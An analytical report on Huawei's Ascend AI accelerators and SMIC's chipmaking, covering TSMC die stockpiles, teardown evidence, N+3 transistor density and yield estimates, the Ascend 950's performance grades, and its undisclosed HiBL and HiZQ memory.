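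The packaging yield is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from unnamed sources and reflects a single point in time, and yields usually improve as manufacturers gain experience. A 90 percent yield would raise the third row to 900,000 and 1.3 million. That change is smaller than the gap between the two die counts, so better information about the dies would narrow the estimate more.

### What the finding changed

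On SemiAnalysis's figures, the stockpile of TSMC dies could have supplied nearly every Ascend in Huawei's 2024 and 2025 shipments. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. In September 2025 it expected Huawei to ship another 805,000 that year, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years' chips would contain about 1.97 million compute dies. Allowing for a 25 percent packaging loss on both models, Huawei would have needed 2.6 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million from TSMC. If nearly half the 2024 units were 910Cs instead, it would have needed just under 3 million.

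This does not mean that they did, since SemiAnalysis includes SMIC's dies in its totals and expected the TSMC stockpile to last until about mid-2026. Still, Huawei's shipments in those years are poor evidence of how many dies SMIC could make. An analyst who treated all 805,000 units as domestic production and projected them forward would be counting a stockpile that Huawei could use only once. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents per 910C, the 750,000 to 1.09 million packages in the table represent 600,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents.

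Huawei also has fewer ways to replenish the stock. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted its Foundry Rule, which restricts the advanced chips that manufacturers such as TSMC can make for unapproved customers. CSIS warned that an approved company might still be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues mention a rumour that another intermediary was still supplying Huawei with TSMC wafers, but could not verify it. TSMC matched the 910C samples to the die it had stopped making, so they do not support the rumour.

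Bloomberg's first article suggested that Huawei's use of TSMC showed China was struggling to make enough advanced chips itself. Other evidence supports that conclusion, including the 20 percent yield that CSIS's sources reported for SMIC's 910B dies. The teardown alone does not, because even with a capable domestic supplier, Huawei could have used extra dies from TSMC to sell more chips and leave more of SMIC's capacity for its phones.

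The finding also weakens attempts to infer SMIC's yield from the 910B's specifications, because any faulty cores on a die made by TSMC would come from TSMC's manufacturing. CSET, for example, suggested that defects at SMIC might explain the chip's low core count.

The same doubt applies to the die photographs that show 25 cores on 666 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware attributed that die to SMIC because SMIC was generally believed to have made the 910B, without measurements of the process. If the photographed die came from TSMC, SMIC's less dense process cannot be why it is so large.

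CSIS uses the same die size, 665.61 square millimetres, to calculate how many 910B dies SMIC gets from a wafer. This may overestimate the number. Based on the gate pitch and cell height in the first table, the same cells would be about 16 percent larger on SMIC's N+2 process than on TSMC's N6. Memory blocks scale differently, and Huawei could have chosen other cells for SMIC, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, it would be surprising if the SMIC version had exactly the same dimensions as TSMC's.

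### Whether any examined die came from SMIC

No public teardown has confirmed a SMIC-made 910B or 910C die. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired chips of both models, and that all of them contained TSMC dies.

The evidence that SMIC makes Ascend dies comes from supply-chain reporting. A CSIS source said about 16 of the roughly 80 dies on each SMIC wafer were fully functional, and SemiAnalysis forecasts SMIC's output from its equipment and capacity. These accounts are detailed and probably right that SMIC is producing the dies. However, they rely on unnamed sources and models, so nobody outside the supply chain has been able to check SMIC's share of the dies against physical chips.

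In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* described the 910C as a SMIC product unrelated to TSMC. TechInsights' samples contradicted this within months.

A few samples can prove that some 910Cs contain TSMC-made dies, but not what share of them do. If a laboratory picked three chips at random from everything Huawei had sold and found TSMC dies in all three, SMIC could still have made the dies in as many as 63 percent of the chips sold, at 95 percent confidence. Ten such chips would lower that limit to 26 percent, and about 30 would bring it below 10 percent.

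Real samples are also not random. Laboratories test whatever chips they can get, and several chips bought from one seller may come from the same batch. If Huawei used its stockpile of TSMC dies first and switched to SMIC later, early samples would tend to contain TSMC dies. For the same reason, finding Samsung memory in one sample and SK Hynix memory in another shows that Huawei had at least two sources, but not what share came from each. Ahmad and Wagner found a similar mixture in the phone processor, where units of the same 16-gigabyte version carried memory from either Samsung or CXMT.

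Dates need similar care, because a company can store a die for years before selling it. 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* reports that TSMC made this Huawei processor in 2020. TechInsights found that the chip used a 5-nanometre process, which some observers had taken as a sign that SMIC had reached that level. A finished package can't be older than its newest component, so a date code on the memory can show that an old die went into a recently assembled chip, but not when the customer bought it.

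### China's restrictions on TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg's article on the 910C, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the listed companies may not trade with China or make new investments there, and that people and organisations in China may not do business with them or send them data. The listing covers TechInsights and nine subsidiaries, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*, which shows no removal date.

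TechInsights continued to study Huawei's products after the restrictions. Two months later, its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) analyzed the Kirin 9030 from Huawei's new Mate 80 Pro Max phone, and the firm has since published a more detailed study of how SMIC makes the chip.

The listing's effect on Ascend teardowns is harder to judge. TechInsights had its 910C before the listing, and AI chips are much harder to obtain than phones, which anyone can buy in a shop and carry abroad. Huawei sells most Ascends inside servers to Chinese companies and computing centres, which now break Chinese law if they supply TechInsights. The ban on sending data could also stop Chinese contacts from telling the firm where and when a sample was bought, making it harder to tell how representative the sample is.

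## What a phone processor reveals about China's chip manufacturing

Analysts measure SMIC's manufacturing by studying the phone processors it makes for Huawei, because these are easier to buy than Ascend chips and no public teardown has found an Ascend die that SMIC made. In 2023 TechInsights found that SMIC had used its N+2 process to make the Kirin 9000s, the processor in the Mate 60 Pro. The chip's features were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than those TechInsights had seen on 5-nanometre chips. Huawei's Kirin 9030, sold in the Mate 80 phones from late 2025, was the first chip known to be made with SMIC's next process, N+3.

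Observers had variously guessed that the new chip used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could settle the question. In December 2025 TechInsights announced that its measurements showed the chip used N+3, a scaled-down version of N+2 that was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. The Express Tribune reported that Huawei and SMIC did not immediately respond to a request for comment. TechInsights released *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) only to subscribers in March, so the public numbers come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of June 2026.

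SMIC can apply the same manufacturing steps to any design, so dimensions measured on the phone chip should also hold for an Ascend die made on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard cells in the parts of the Kirin 9030 they sampled, whereas TSMC offers two for its N6 process. An Ascend designer therefore probably has to use the same cells. The phone chip is a much poorer guide to what share of large AI dies would work.

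### Calculating transistor density

Analysts measure the spacing of the transistors' gates (the gate pitch), of their fins (the fin pitch) and of the wires above the transistors (the metal pitch). Each layer of wires has its own pitch, and the lowest layer usually has one of the smallest. On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres, a fin pitch of 30 to 32 nanometres and a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

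Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, but nobody counts them. Analysts calculate it from the gate pitch and the cell height (the height of a row of transistors). Ahmad and Wagner use a weighted average of two common circuits: a NAND gate, which is a simple logic circuit, counts for 60 percent, and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit, counts for 40 percent. Their results match a NAND gate with 4 transistors that is 3 gate pitches wide, and a flip-flop with 32 transistors that is 19 gate pitches wide. With N+3's cell height of 228 nanometres, the calculation is:

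NAND gate: 4 ÷ (3 × 57 × 228 square nanometres) = 102.6 million per square millimetre

flip-flop: 32 ÷ (19 × 57 × 228 square nanometres) = 129.6 million per square millimetre

density: 0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4 million per square millimetre

The same calculation gives 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which agrees with the published figure, and about 93 million for N+2. N+3 is therefore 22 percent denser than N+2. It is also 5 percent denser than N6, entirely because its cells are 12 nanometres shorter.

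The two Kirin chips can be used to check this arithmetic. Based on the dimensions, a circuit should take up 18 percent less area on N+3 than on N+2. One processor core, whose design hardly changed, is about 22 percent smaller in the Kirin 9030, made on N+3, than in the Kirin 9020, made on N+2. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of this reduction to the new process and the rest to a better layout. A block of shared cache shrank by 18 percent.

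Huawei's own density figures are not comparable with these. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's roadmap lists 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, 37 percent more than the 113.4 million calculated from the measurements. For 2030 the roadmap lists 292 million, against 215 million in Ahmad and Wagner's version. The proportional gap is almost the same in both years, which suggests a consistent difference in counting. An analyst who compared Huawei's 155 million with the roughly 138 million of TSMC's N5 would wrongly conclude that SMIC had already passed the 5-nanometre generation.

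### How N+3 can beat Intel on pitch and trail on density

*Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres, tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use the company's advanced 18A process. But it also reports that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than 18A.

Metal pitch affects density only indirectly. It is not in the density formula, but a cell must be tall enough for the wires that run through it. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced the metal pitch by 19 percent, from 40 nanometres to 32.5, but the cell height by only 9.5 percent. It used the tighter pitch to fit five signal wires into each cell instead of four, so the space for wires hardly changed, going from 160 nanometres to 162.5. Intel moved the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which leaves the front free for signals.

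The comparison also mixes two types of 18A cell. Panther Lake has a 36-nanometre pitch because Intel built much of it from high-performance cells, which have a density of about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. The 38 percent gap refers to Intel's high-density cells, which have a density of about 184 million and presumably use the 32-nanometre pitch that 18A also supports. N+3 has a tighter pitch than the high-performance cells but is 31 percent less dense. It is also less dense than the high-density cells and presumably has a wider pitch.

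SMIC also has to do more work to make such fine wires. Export controls prevent it from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which cannot print a pitch finer than roughly 80 nanometres in a single exposure. To make finer patterns, a manufacturer prints coarse lines, coats their sides with another material and removes the originals, which leaves two thin lines for each one printed, or four if it does this twice.

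Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC printed N+3's fins at a pitch of 128 nanometres, then quadrupled the pattern to reach a pitch of 32. The lowest wires alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which also fits quadrupling. On N6, doubling is enough for the lowest wires. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment. The images show whether a pattern was doubled or quadrupled but not what kind of light was used, so the evidence that SMIC works without EUV comes from the export controls.

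### What "7 nm" and "5 nm" mean

The most closely spaced features on N+3, the fins, are about 30 nanometres apart, so nothing on it has a pitch of 7 or 5 nanometres. Node names once corresponded to a dimension of the transistor, but manufacturers now use them to label generations, and each company chooses its own names.

| Process | Usual label | Minimum metal pitch (nanometres) | Density (million transistors per square millimetre) |
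|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 7 nm | 40 | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 6 nm | About 40 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 7 nm, sometimes 5 nm | 32.5 | 113 |
| Intel 18A, high-performance cells | 1.8 nm | 36 | About 164 |
| Intel 18A, high-density cells | 1.8 nm | 32 | About 184 |

Analysts apply node labels loosely. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology", a week after the firm had stressed the gap between N+3 and 5 nanometres. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, treats N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6, although N+2's measured dimensions make it 14 percent less dense.

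Comparing transistor densities avoids this confusion. N+3 is slightly denser than N6 and 18 percent less dense than N5, which TSMC was already using for Huawei's phone chips in 2020. Epoch AI puts N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the density of N+3. An Ascend die made on N+3 would therefore have about half as many transistors as a Rubin die of the same size.

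Density does not measure speed or efficiency. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work while drawing 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and some from the manufacturing process, but the density figure does not show how much comes from each.

Ahmad and Wagner also use the formula to project the density of SMIC's next process, N+4. With a gate pitch of 54 nanometres and a cell height of 198 nanometres, N+4 would match TSMC's N5 at 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. They consider each change plausible but expect making both to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in 2028, so on this projection that chip would have the transistor density of a process TSMC introduced eight years earlier.

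### How yield falls with die area

If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, a die of area A contains D × A defects on average. The probability that it contains none is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020, assuming that 70 percent of its dies work. That implies one defect per 384 square millimetres of silicon. The yield of a die with an area of A square millimetres is then 0.7 raised to the power of A ÷ 137. A 400-square-millimetre die covers the area of 2.9 phone dies, all of which must be free of defects.

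The 70 percent figure is an assumption about N+2, the process SMIC used for the Kirin 9020. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Die area (square millimetres) | If 50% of phone dies work | If 70% work | If 90% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (each Ascend 950 compute die) | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| 665 (each 910B or 910C compute die) | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| 800 (near the maximum size) | 2% | 12% | 54% |

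One outside report supports the middle column for N+2. CSIS's source gave a 20 percent yield for SMIC's 910B dies, close to the 18 percent in the table. A 20 percent yield at 665 square millimetres implies about 72 percent for the phone die. No comparable report exists for N+3. Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its tight metal pitch. He based this forecast on the difficulty of the process, not on a count of working dies.

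The formula also assumes that defects are spread evenly. In practice they tend to cluster, so some dies contain several and others have none. A common variant of the formula allows for this. With moderate clustering (a clustering parameter of 2) and the same 70 percent starting point, it gives higher yields of 41 percent at 400 square millimetres, 26 percent at 665 and 22 percent at 800.

### Why a die with a defect may still be usable

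The formula counts every die with a defect as lost. This suits a phone processor better than an AI chip, whose maker can switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip. Huawei, for example, sells the 910B3 with 20 cores enabled out of the 25 that Tom's Hardware reports are on the die.

To estimate usable dies, an analyst can replace the total area in the formula with the area where a defect would be fatal. If each of the 910B's 25 cores is the size of an original 910 core plus a second vector unit, the cores together take up about 165 square millimetres, a quarter of the die. More than five faulty cores on one die would be very rare at the assumed defect rate, so the core area can be excluded for the 20-core grades, which raises their estimated yield from 18 percent to 27 percent.

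Designers can also add spare rows to a cache to replace faulty ones. If half of each die could tolerate defects, for example, 42 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies and 59 percent of the 400-square-millimetre dies would be usable. CSIS's 20 percent figure may understate SMIC's useful output because it covers only fully functional dies.

Huawei may also be doing this with the Ascend 950. The chip's headline figure is 2 PFLOPS at FP4, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports 1.56 PFLOPS for the Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR. Either switched-off cores or a lower clock speed would explain the difference.

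Smaller dies reduce the losses further. At the assumed defect rate, SMIC would process about 6,400 square millimetres of silicon for each perfect 800-square-millimetre die. Two perfect 400-square-millimetre dies would need only about 2,300, because SMIC can test the dies separately and discard the bad ones before assembly. Joining them in one package causes additional losses, but only severe ones would cancel this nearly threefold saving.

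### Whether SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3

TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (17 March 2026) that N+3 "will not be a viable solution for data center AI chips". It expected low yields because the process was new, DUV had limits, and AI dies were much larger than phone dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing the Ascend 950PR that quarter, with compute dies made on N+3.

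Part of the disagreement is about what counts as viable. TechInsights was judging commercial success, and acknowledged that China might continue with the process out of national pride. Huawei cannot legally order equivalent dies from TSMC, so it may accept yields that would ruin a company with a choice of suppliers. At a yield of 35 percent, each die would be expensive, but production would still be possible.

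TechInsights' argument is also weaker for smaller dies. Two months later, its *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. The Ascend 950 fits that description, with two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for each of the 910C's two. The process alone cannot explain this reduction. Based on gate pitch and cell height, the 910C's die would shrink by only about 5 percent, to 632 square millimetres, if it moved from TSMC's 7-nanometre technology to N+3. Huawei must have chosen a smaller design, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to improve yield.

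The 950PR could have been made on N+3, but the schedule would have been tight. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three on similar nodes. Huawei shipped 950PR samples in January 2026. If those took eight months, SMIC started them around May 2025, half a year before the first N+3 phone went on sale. Huawei would then have committed its main AI chip to N+3 before SMIC had much experience making even small dies on it.

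Very little about the 950's process has been confirmed since. Tom's Hardware also states that SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3 but names no source. In September 2026 Huawei reported progress on SuperPoDs built from the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). This is evidence that the chip is in working systems, but not of how SMIC makes it. It appears that nobody has published a teardown of a 950 and that neither Huawei nor SMIC has publicly confirmed the node. N+3 is the most likely node, but this is still an inference.

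Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, adds some indirect support. Huawei announced it on 7 September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). The chip consists of two dies bonded face to face. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open, and Bùi reports that the compute die uses N+3 and the other die, which holds cache and external connections, uses N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If the identification is right, SMIC has kept N+3 in production for a second generation of phones, though this would still be evidence only about small dies.

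A cross-section of a 950 compute die could show whether it uses N+2 or N+3, because the two processes have different gate pitches. The answer would change forecasts of Huawei's later chips, since moving to N+3 would fit 22 percent more transistors into the same area only if the 950 uses N+2. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to stay on the same process as the 950, in which case Huawei would need larger dies, or more dies per package, to add transistors.

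### Yield, cost and output

Even a teardown of the 950 would leave its yield unknown, because laboratories see only dies that passed the manufacturer's tests. In the Kirin 9030, for example, Ahmad and Wagner found fins about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and less rounded at the top. This shape gives the gate better control of the current, so on this measure N+3 looks like the better process. But tall, thin fins are harder to make, and dies whose fins failed were never put in phones.

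Images of a chip provide some evidence about its cost. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks that SMIC used to print the chip, and more masks generally mean more processing steps. Converting those steps into a price per wafer also requires the cost of SMIC's machines, the number of wafers they process per hour and any state subsidy, none of which the images show.

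An image of a die also can't show how many wafers SMIC makes each month. Strong phone sales would be evidence that SMIC can make many small dies, but they wouldn't show whether Huawei is using most of its N+3 wafers for phones or reserving a growing share for Ascend AI chips.

In future, a die image may not show which company made the chip. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chip manufacturer, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies the processes closely, its dies will have the same gate pitch and cell height as SMIC's, and an analyst who attributes them all to SMIC will overlook a second source of supply.

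## Huawei's Ascend 950: headline figures, product grades and undisclosed memory

The Ascend 950 succeeds the 910C and is the first Ascend to support 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP8 and FP4). Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced it in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, giving headline figures of 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4. Huawei sells two grades built on the same pair of compute dies: the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

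A Huawei white paper on the chip's architecture later divided the series into grades with 36, 32 or 28 active cores per package. Their peak figures, in TFLOPS, are:

| Active cores | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | Top grade of the 950DT |
| 32 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 950PR; 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
| 28 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 950PR in the Atlas 350 card; 950DT in the Atlas 650E server |

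Only the 36-core grade reaches the headline performance, and the white paper lists that grade only for the 950DT. The Atlas 350, which went on sale in March 2026, uses a 28-core 950PR, so it has about a fifth less FP8 performance than the headline figure. Its FP4 figure is 28/36 of the top grade's, so the shortfall comes from disabled cores rather than a lower clock speed.

Huawei's listings for 950DT systems also fall short of the headline figures. Huawei rates a 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8, or 919 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the 32-core grade. It rates the eight-chip Atlas 650E at 6.43 PFLOPS, or 804 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the 28-core grade. Both systems have 96 GB of memory per chip, not the 144 GB Xu had promised.

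The SuperPoD's link speed is lower too, at 1.68 TB/s per chip instead of 2 TB/s. According to the white paper, each chip has 18 ports with a combined speed of 2,016 GB/s, so 1.68 TB/s is the combined speed of 15 ports.

Packages with all 36 cores working may be scarce, or Huawei may be keeping them for other customers. As with the 910B, the grades on sale do not reveal the defect rate.

### Decoding the white paper's figures

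The published figures are enough to infer the chip's clock speed. The matrix units run twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16, and twice as fast again at FP4, but the chip's total throughput does not quite double at each step. The 36-core grade delivers 547 TFLOPS at FP16, 1,034 at FP8 and 2,007 at FP4, so part of each total must be the same in every format.

Subtracting the FP16 figure from the FP8 figure removes that constant part and leaves 487 TFLOPS, the matrix units' contribution at FP16. The other 60 TFLOPS of the FP16 figure must come from the vector units.

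The next step assumes that each core's matrix unit still performs 8,192 operations per cycle, the figure TechInsights reported for the original 910:

clock speed = 487 trillion ÷ (36 cores × 8,192 operations) = 1.65 billion cycles per second

At that speed, 60 TFLOPS is about 1,010 vector operations per core per cycle. The true number is probably 1,024, a power of two, since the published figures are rounded. The totals per core per cycle are then:

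| Format | Matrix operations | Vector operations | Total | Vector share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 9,216 | 11% |
| FP8 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 17,408 | 6% |
| FP4 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 33,792 | 3% |

Multiplying these totals by the core count and 1.65 GHz reproduces all nine figures in the table of grades if Huawei rounds down. For example, 9,216 × 28 × 1.65 billion is 425.8 TFLOPS, which Huawei gives as 425.

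The white paper also lists the vector units' speed on 32-bit numbers as 27 TFLOPS for the 32-core grade and 23 for the 28-core grade. Half of 1,024 operations per cycle at 1.65 GHz would give 27.0 and 23.7, so the vector estimate is consistent with figures that weren't used to derive it.

The clock speed is less certain, because the figures determine only the product of clock speed and operations per cycle. A core with a matrix unit twice as large, running at 0.825 GHz, would have the same peak. Since 0.825 GHz is less than half the 910B's clock speed, 1.65 GHz is much more likely, but only a reading from a working chip would confirm it.

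Vector units contributed just under 6 percent of the 910B's FP16 figure. The 950 can perform twice as many vector operations per core, which fits Xu's statement that Huawei gave more of the chip to vector processing. The H100's figures cover matrix units only, and the comparable figures for the 36-core grade are 487 TFLOPS at FP16 and 973 at FP8.

By coincidence, 36 cores without their vector units have the same FP16 peak as 32 cores with them. An unexplained figure of 486 or 487 TFLOPS could therefore refer to either grade.

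### How the number format changes the ranking

The 950 is slower than the 910C at FP16. It has at most 36 active cores, against 48, and runs at about 1.65 GHz instead of 1.8 GHz, but each core does 6 percent more operations per cycle. Together, these differences give the 950 73 percent of the older chip's 752 TFLOPS (0.75 × 0.917 × 1.059). But the 950 has 40 percent less compute silicon, so its FP16 throughput per square millimetre of that silicon is higher.

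| Format | 910C (TFLOPS) | 950, 28 to 36 cores (TFLOPS) | H100 (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 752 | 425 to 547 | 989 |
| 8-bit integers | About 1,500 | 804 or 919 (950PR) | 1,979 |
| FP8 | Not supported | 804 to 1,034 | 1,979 |
| FP4 | Not supported | 1,561 to 2,007 | Not supported |

The 910C does support 8-bit integers, as Tom's Hardware notes, and is also faster than the 950 with them. Integers suit many inference tasks but are harder to use in training, where values vary over a much wider range. FP8 handles that range better. Xu also promoted HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, saying it is almost as precise as FP16.

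Epoch AI converts the Ascend 950 to H100-equivalents using its FP8 performance, but uses 16-bit performance for the 910C because that chip lacks FP8. The 950's headline 1 PFLOPS at FP8 equals 0.51 of an H100, while the 910C's 16-bit peak equals 0.76 to 0.81, depending on whether the analyst uses 752 or 800 TFLOPS. The older 910C therefore scores about 50 to 60 percent higher than the 950.

Ranking the 910C above the 950 is right for a developer who trains at FP16, because the 950 scores only 0.43 to 0.55 of an H100 at that precision. The ranking is misleading for a developer who trains at FP8. An H100 then runs at 1,979 TFLOPS, while a 910C still has to work at FP16 and reaches 752 TFLOPS, or 0.38 of an H100. The 950 scores 0.41 to 0.52 in the same comparison, ahead of the 910C.

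The choice also affects national totals. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, assuming about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. If the 950PRs all had 28 cores and the 950DTs 32, the total would fall by about 87,000. Comparing the 910C with an H100 at FP8 would lower it by roughly another 170,000. Together these changes would reduce the estimate by almost 30 percent without changing the number of chips.

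The comparison most favorable to the 950 sets its FP4 figure against the H100's FP8 figure, because the H100 doesn't support FP4. The top 950 has 2,007 TFLOPS and the H100 has 1,979, so the chips look equal even though the precisions differ. Nvidia's B300 does support FP4, and Epoch AI gives it a peak of 13.5 PFLOPS, nearly seven times the 950's.

FP4 also reduces the memory a model takes up. In TrendForce's example, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at FP4. A 950PR with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth could read those 35 GB about 46 times a second. The 910C, with twice the bandwidth, could read the 70 GB of an 8-bit version at the same rate. So the smaller format can make up for the 950PR's slower memory, if the model still gives good answers at 4 bits.

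### The claim of 2.8 times the H20

Huawei advertised the Atlas 350 as having more than 2.8 times the performance of the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware reported the ratio as 2.87 and linked it to the card's 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4. It added that nobody could verify the claim, because the H20 does not support FP4.

Huawei probably calculated the ratio at FP16, which both chips support, and the number was later paired with the card's FP4 figure. The H20 has 148 TFLOPS at FP16 and 296 at FP8. At FP16, the ratio is 425 ÷ 148, or 2.87. Comparing both chips at FP8 gives 2.7, and dividing the card's FP4 figure by the H20's FP8 figure gives 5.3.

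On that reading, the claim fairly compares two specification sheets, except that Huawei's figure includes vector units while Nvidia's 148 TFLOPS covers only matrix units. The Huawei card's matrix units reach about 378 TFLOPS, which lowers the ratio to 2.6.

The claim also covers only arithmetic. The H20 has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the Atlas 350 has 1.4 TB/s, so the H20's lead in bandwidth is almost as large as the Atlas 350's claimed lead in arithmetic. Bandwidth usually limits decode, though Huawei sells the Atlas 350 for prefill.

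### What HiBL and HiZQ might be

Huawei's 950PR uses memory called HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. Huawei does not disclose who makes either memory, nor how the 950PR's is built. Xu called both "proprietary HBMs" and described HiBL as a low-cost type that is more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E.

Epoch AI infers that HiBL is something close to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory found in phones and laptops, rather than HBM in the usual sense. Part of the evidence is that the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, although both have up to 128 GB of memory.

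In the white paper, the 28-core 950PR has 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s. Its memory capacity, bandwidth and cache are each an eighth less than the 32-core version's. Huawei seems to switch off a slice of the die together with the memory attached to it. If so, the full version's memory consists of eight equal parts, each with 16 GB and 200 GB/s. The foreign HBM2E stacks that Huawei stockpiled also hold 16 GB each, but eight of them give the 910C 3.2 TB/s, or 400 GB/s per stack. Huawei would have had little reason to run such scarce memory at half speed, which suggests that the 950PR uses a different kind.

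The low bandwidth shows that Huawei did not need ordinary HBM, but it does not prove that the memory is LPDDR, since Huawei could have designed a slow form of HBM. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches the same 1.6 TB/s with unstacked graphics memory. LPDDR5X carries about 8.5 billion bits per second on each data line, so 1.6 TB/s would take about 1,500 lines. That is a very wide connection for LPDDR, though a single HBM2E stack has 1,024 lines.

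The timing supports the same conclusion. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could not make enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips but was already making LPDDR in large quantities. This argument depends on the accuracy of outside estimates of CXMT's output and of Huawei's plans for the chip.

The third piece of evidence is a photograph said to show the 950PR. Two compute dies sit in the middle, and what appear to be memory modules lie above and below them, too far away for HBM. HBM needs thousands of very short wires, so it has to sit right beside the compute die. If the photograph is genuine, it is the strongest evidence of the three, but nobody has authenticated it, and Epoch AI itself calls it "purported".

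Other publications take Huawei's wording more literally. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* treated the 950PR's memory as HBM that Huawei would make in-house, but called this a bold claim. One TrendForce report described HiBL as self-developed HBM and concluded that Huawei now fully controlled its most critical memory. That does not follow, because a company can design memory and still depend on another company to make it. The report also credited HiBL with raising interconnect bandwidth 2.5 times, but Xu's figure was for the links between chips, and the 950PR's memory bandwidth fell. A separate TrendForce report called HiBL a "memory system" and reserved the term HBM for HiZQ.

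Epoch AI also suggests that CXMT may have built a custom memory for Huawei that follows neither the HBM nor the LPDDR standard. Huawei would have little need for an industry standard if it bought from a single supplier. A custom memory would explain both the name "proprietary HBM" and the low bandwidth, but the public evidence is not enough to distinguish this possibility from LPDDR. Conventional HBM fits the evidence worst of the proposed explanations.

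Whether HiBL is Chinese-made HBM matters for estimates of China's memory industry. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would need 84 to 96 million gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese-made HBM going into Ascends that year is about 23 million gigabytes. If HiBL were Chinese-made HBM, China would be producing several times more HBM than analysts believe. An X-ray or cross-section of one Atlas 350 would show whether the memory is stacked beside the compute dies.

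More is known about HiZQ, the memory in the 950DT. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's documentation gives the chip four HBM stacks, and both the 96 GB and 144 GB versions have 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The smaller version must have four shorter stacks, probably with eight memory dies each instead of twelve, because disabling a faulty stack in the larger version would leave 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Each stack provides 1 TB/s, which requires at least HBM3. Shorter stacks are easier to make and closer to what CXMT can probably mass-produce, but these figures are also consistent with smuggled foreign memory.

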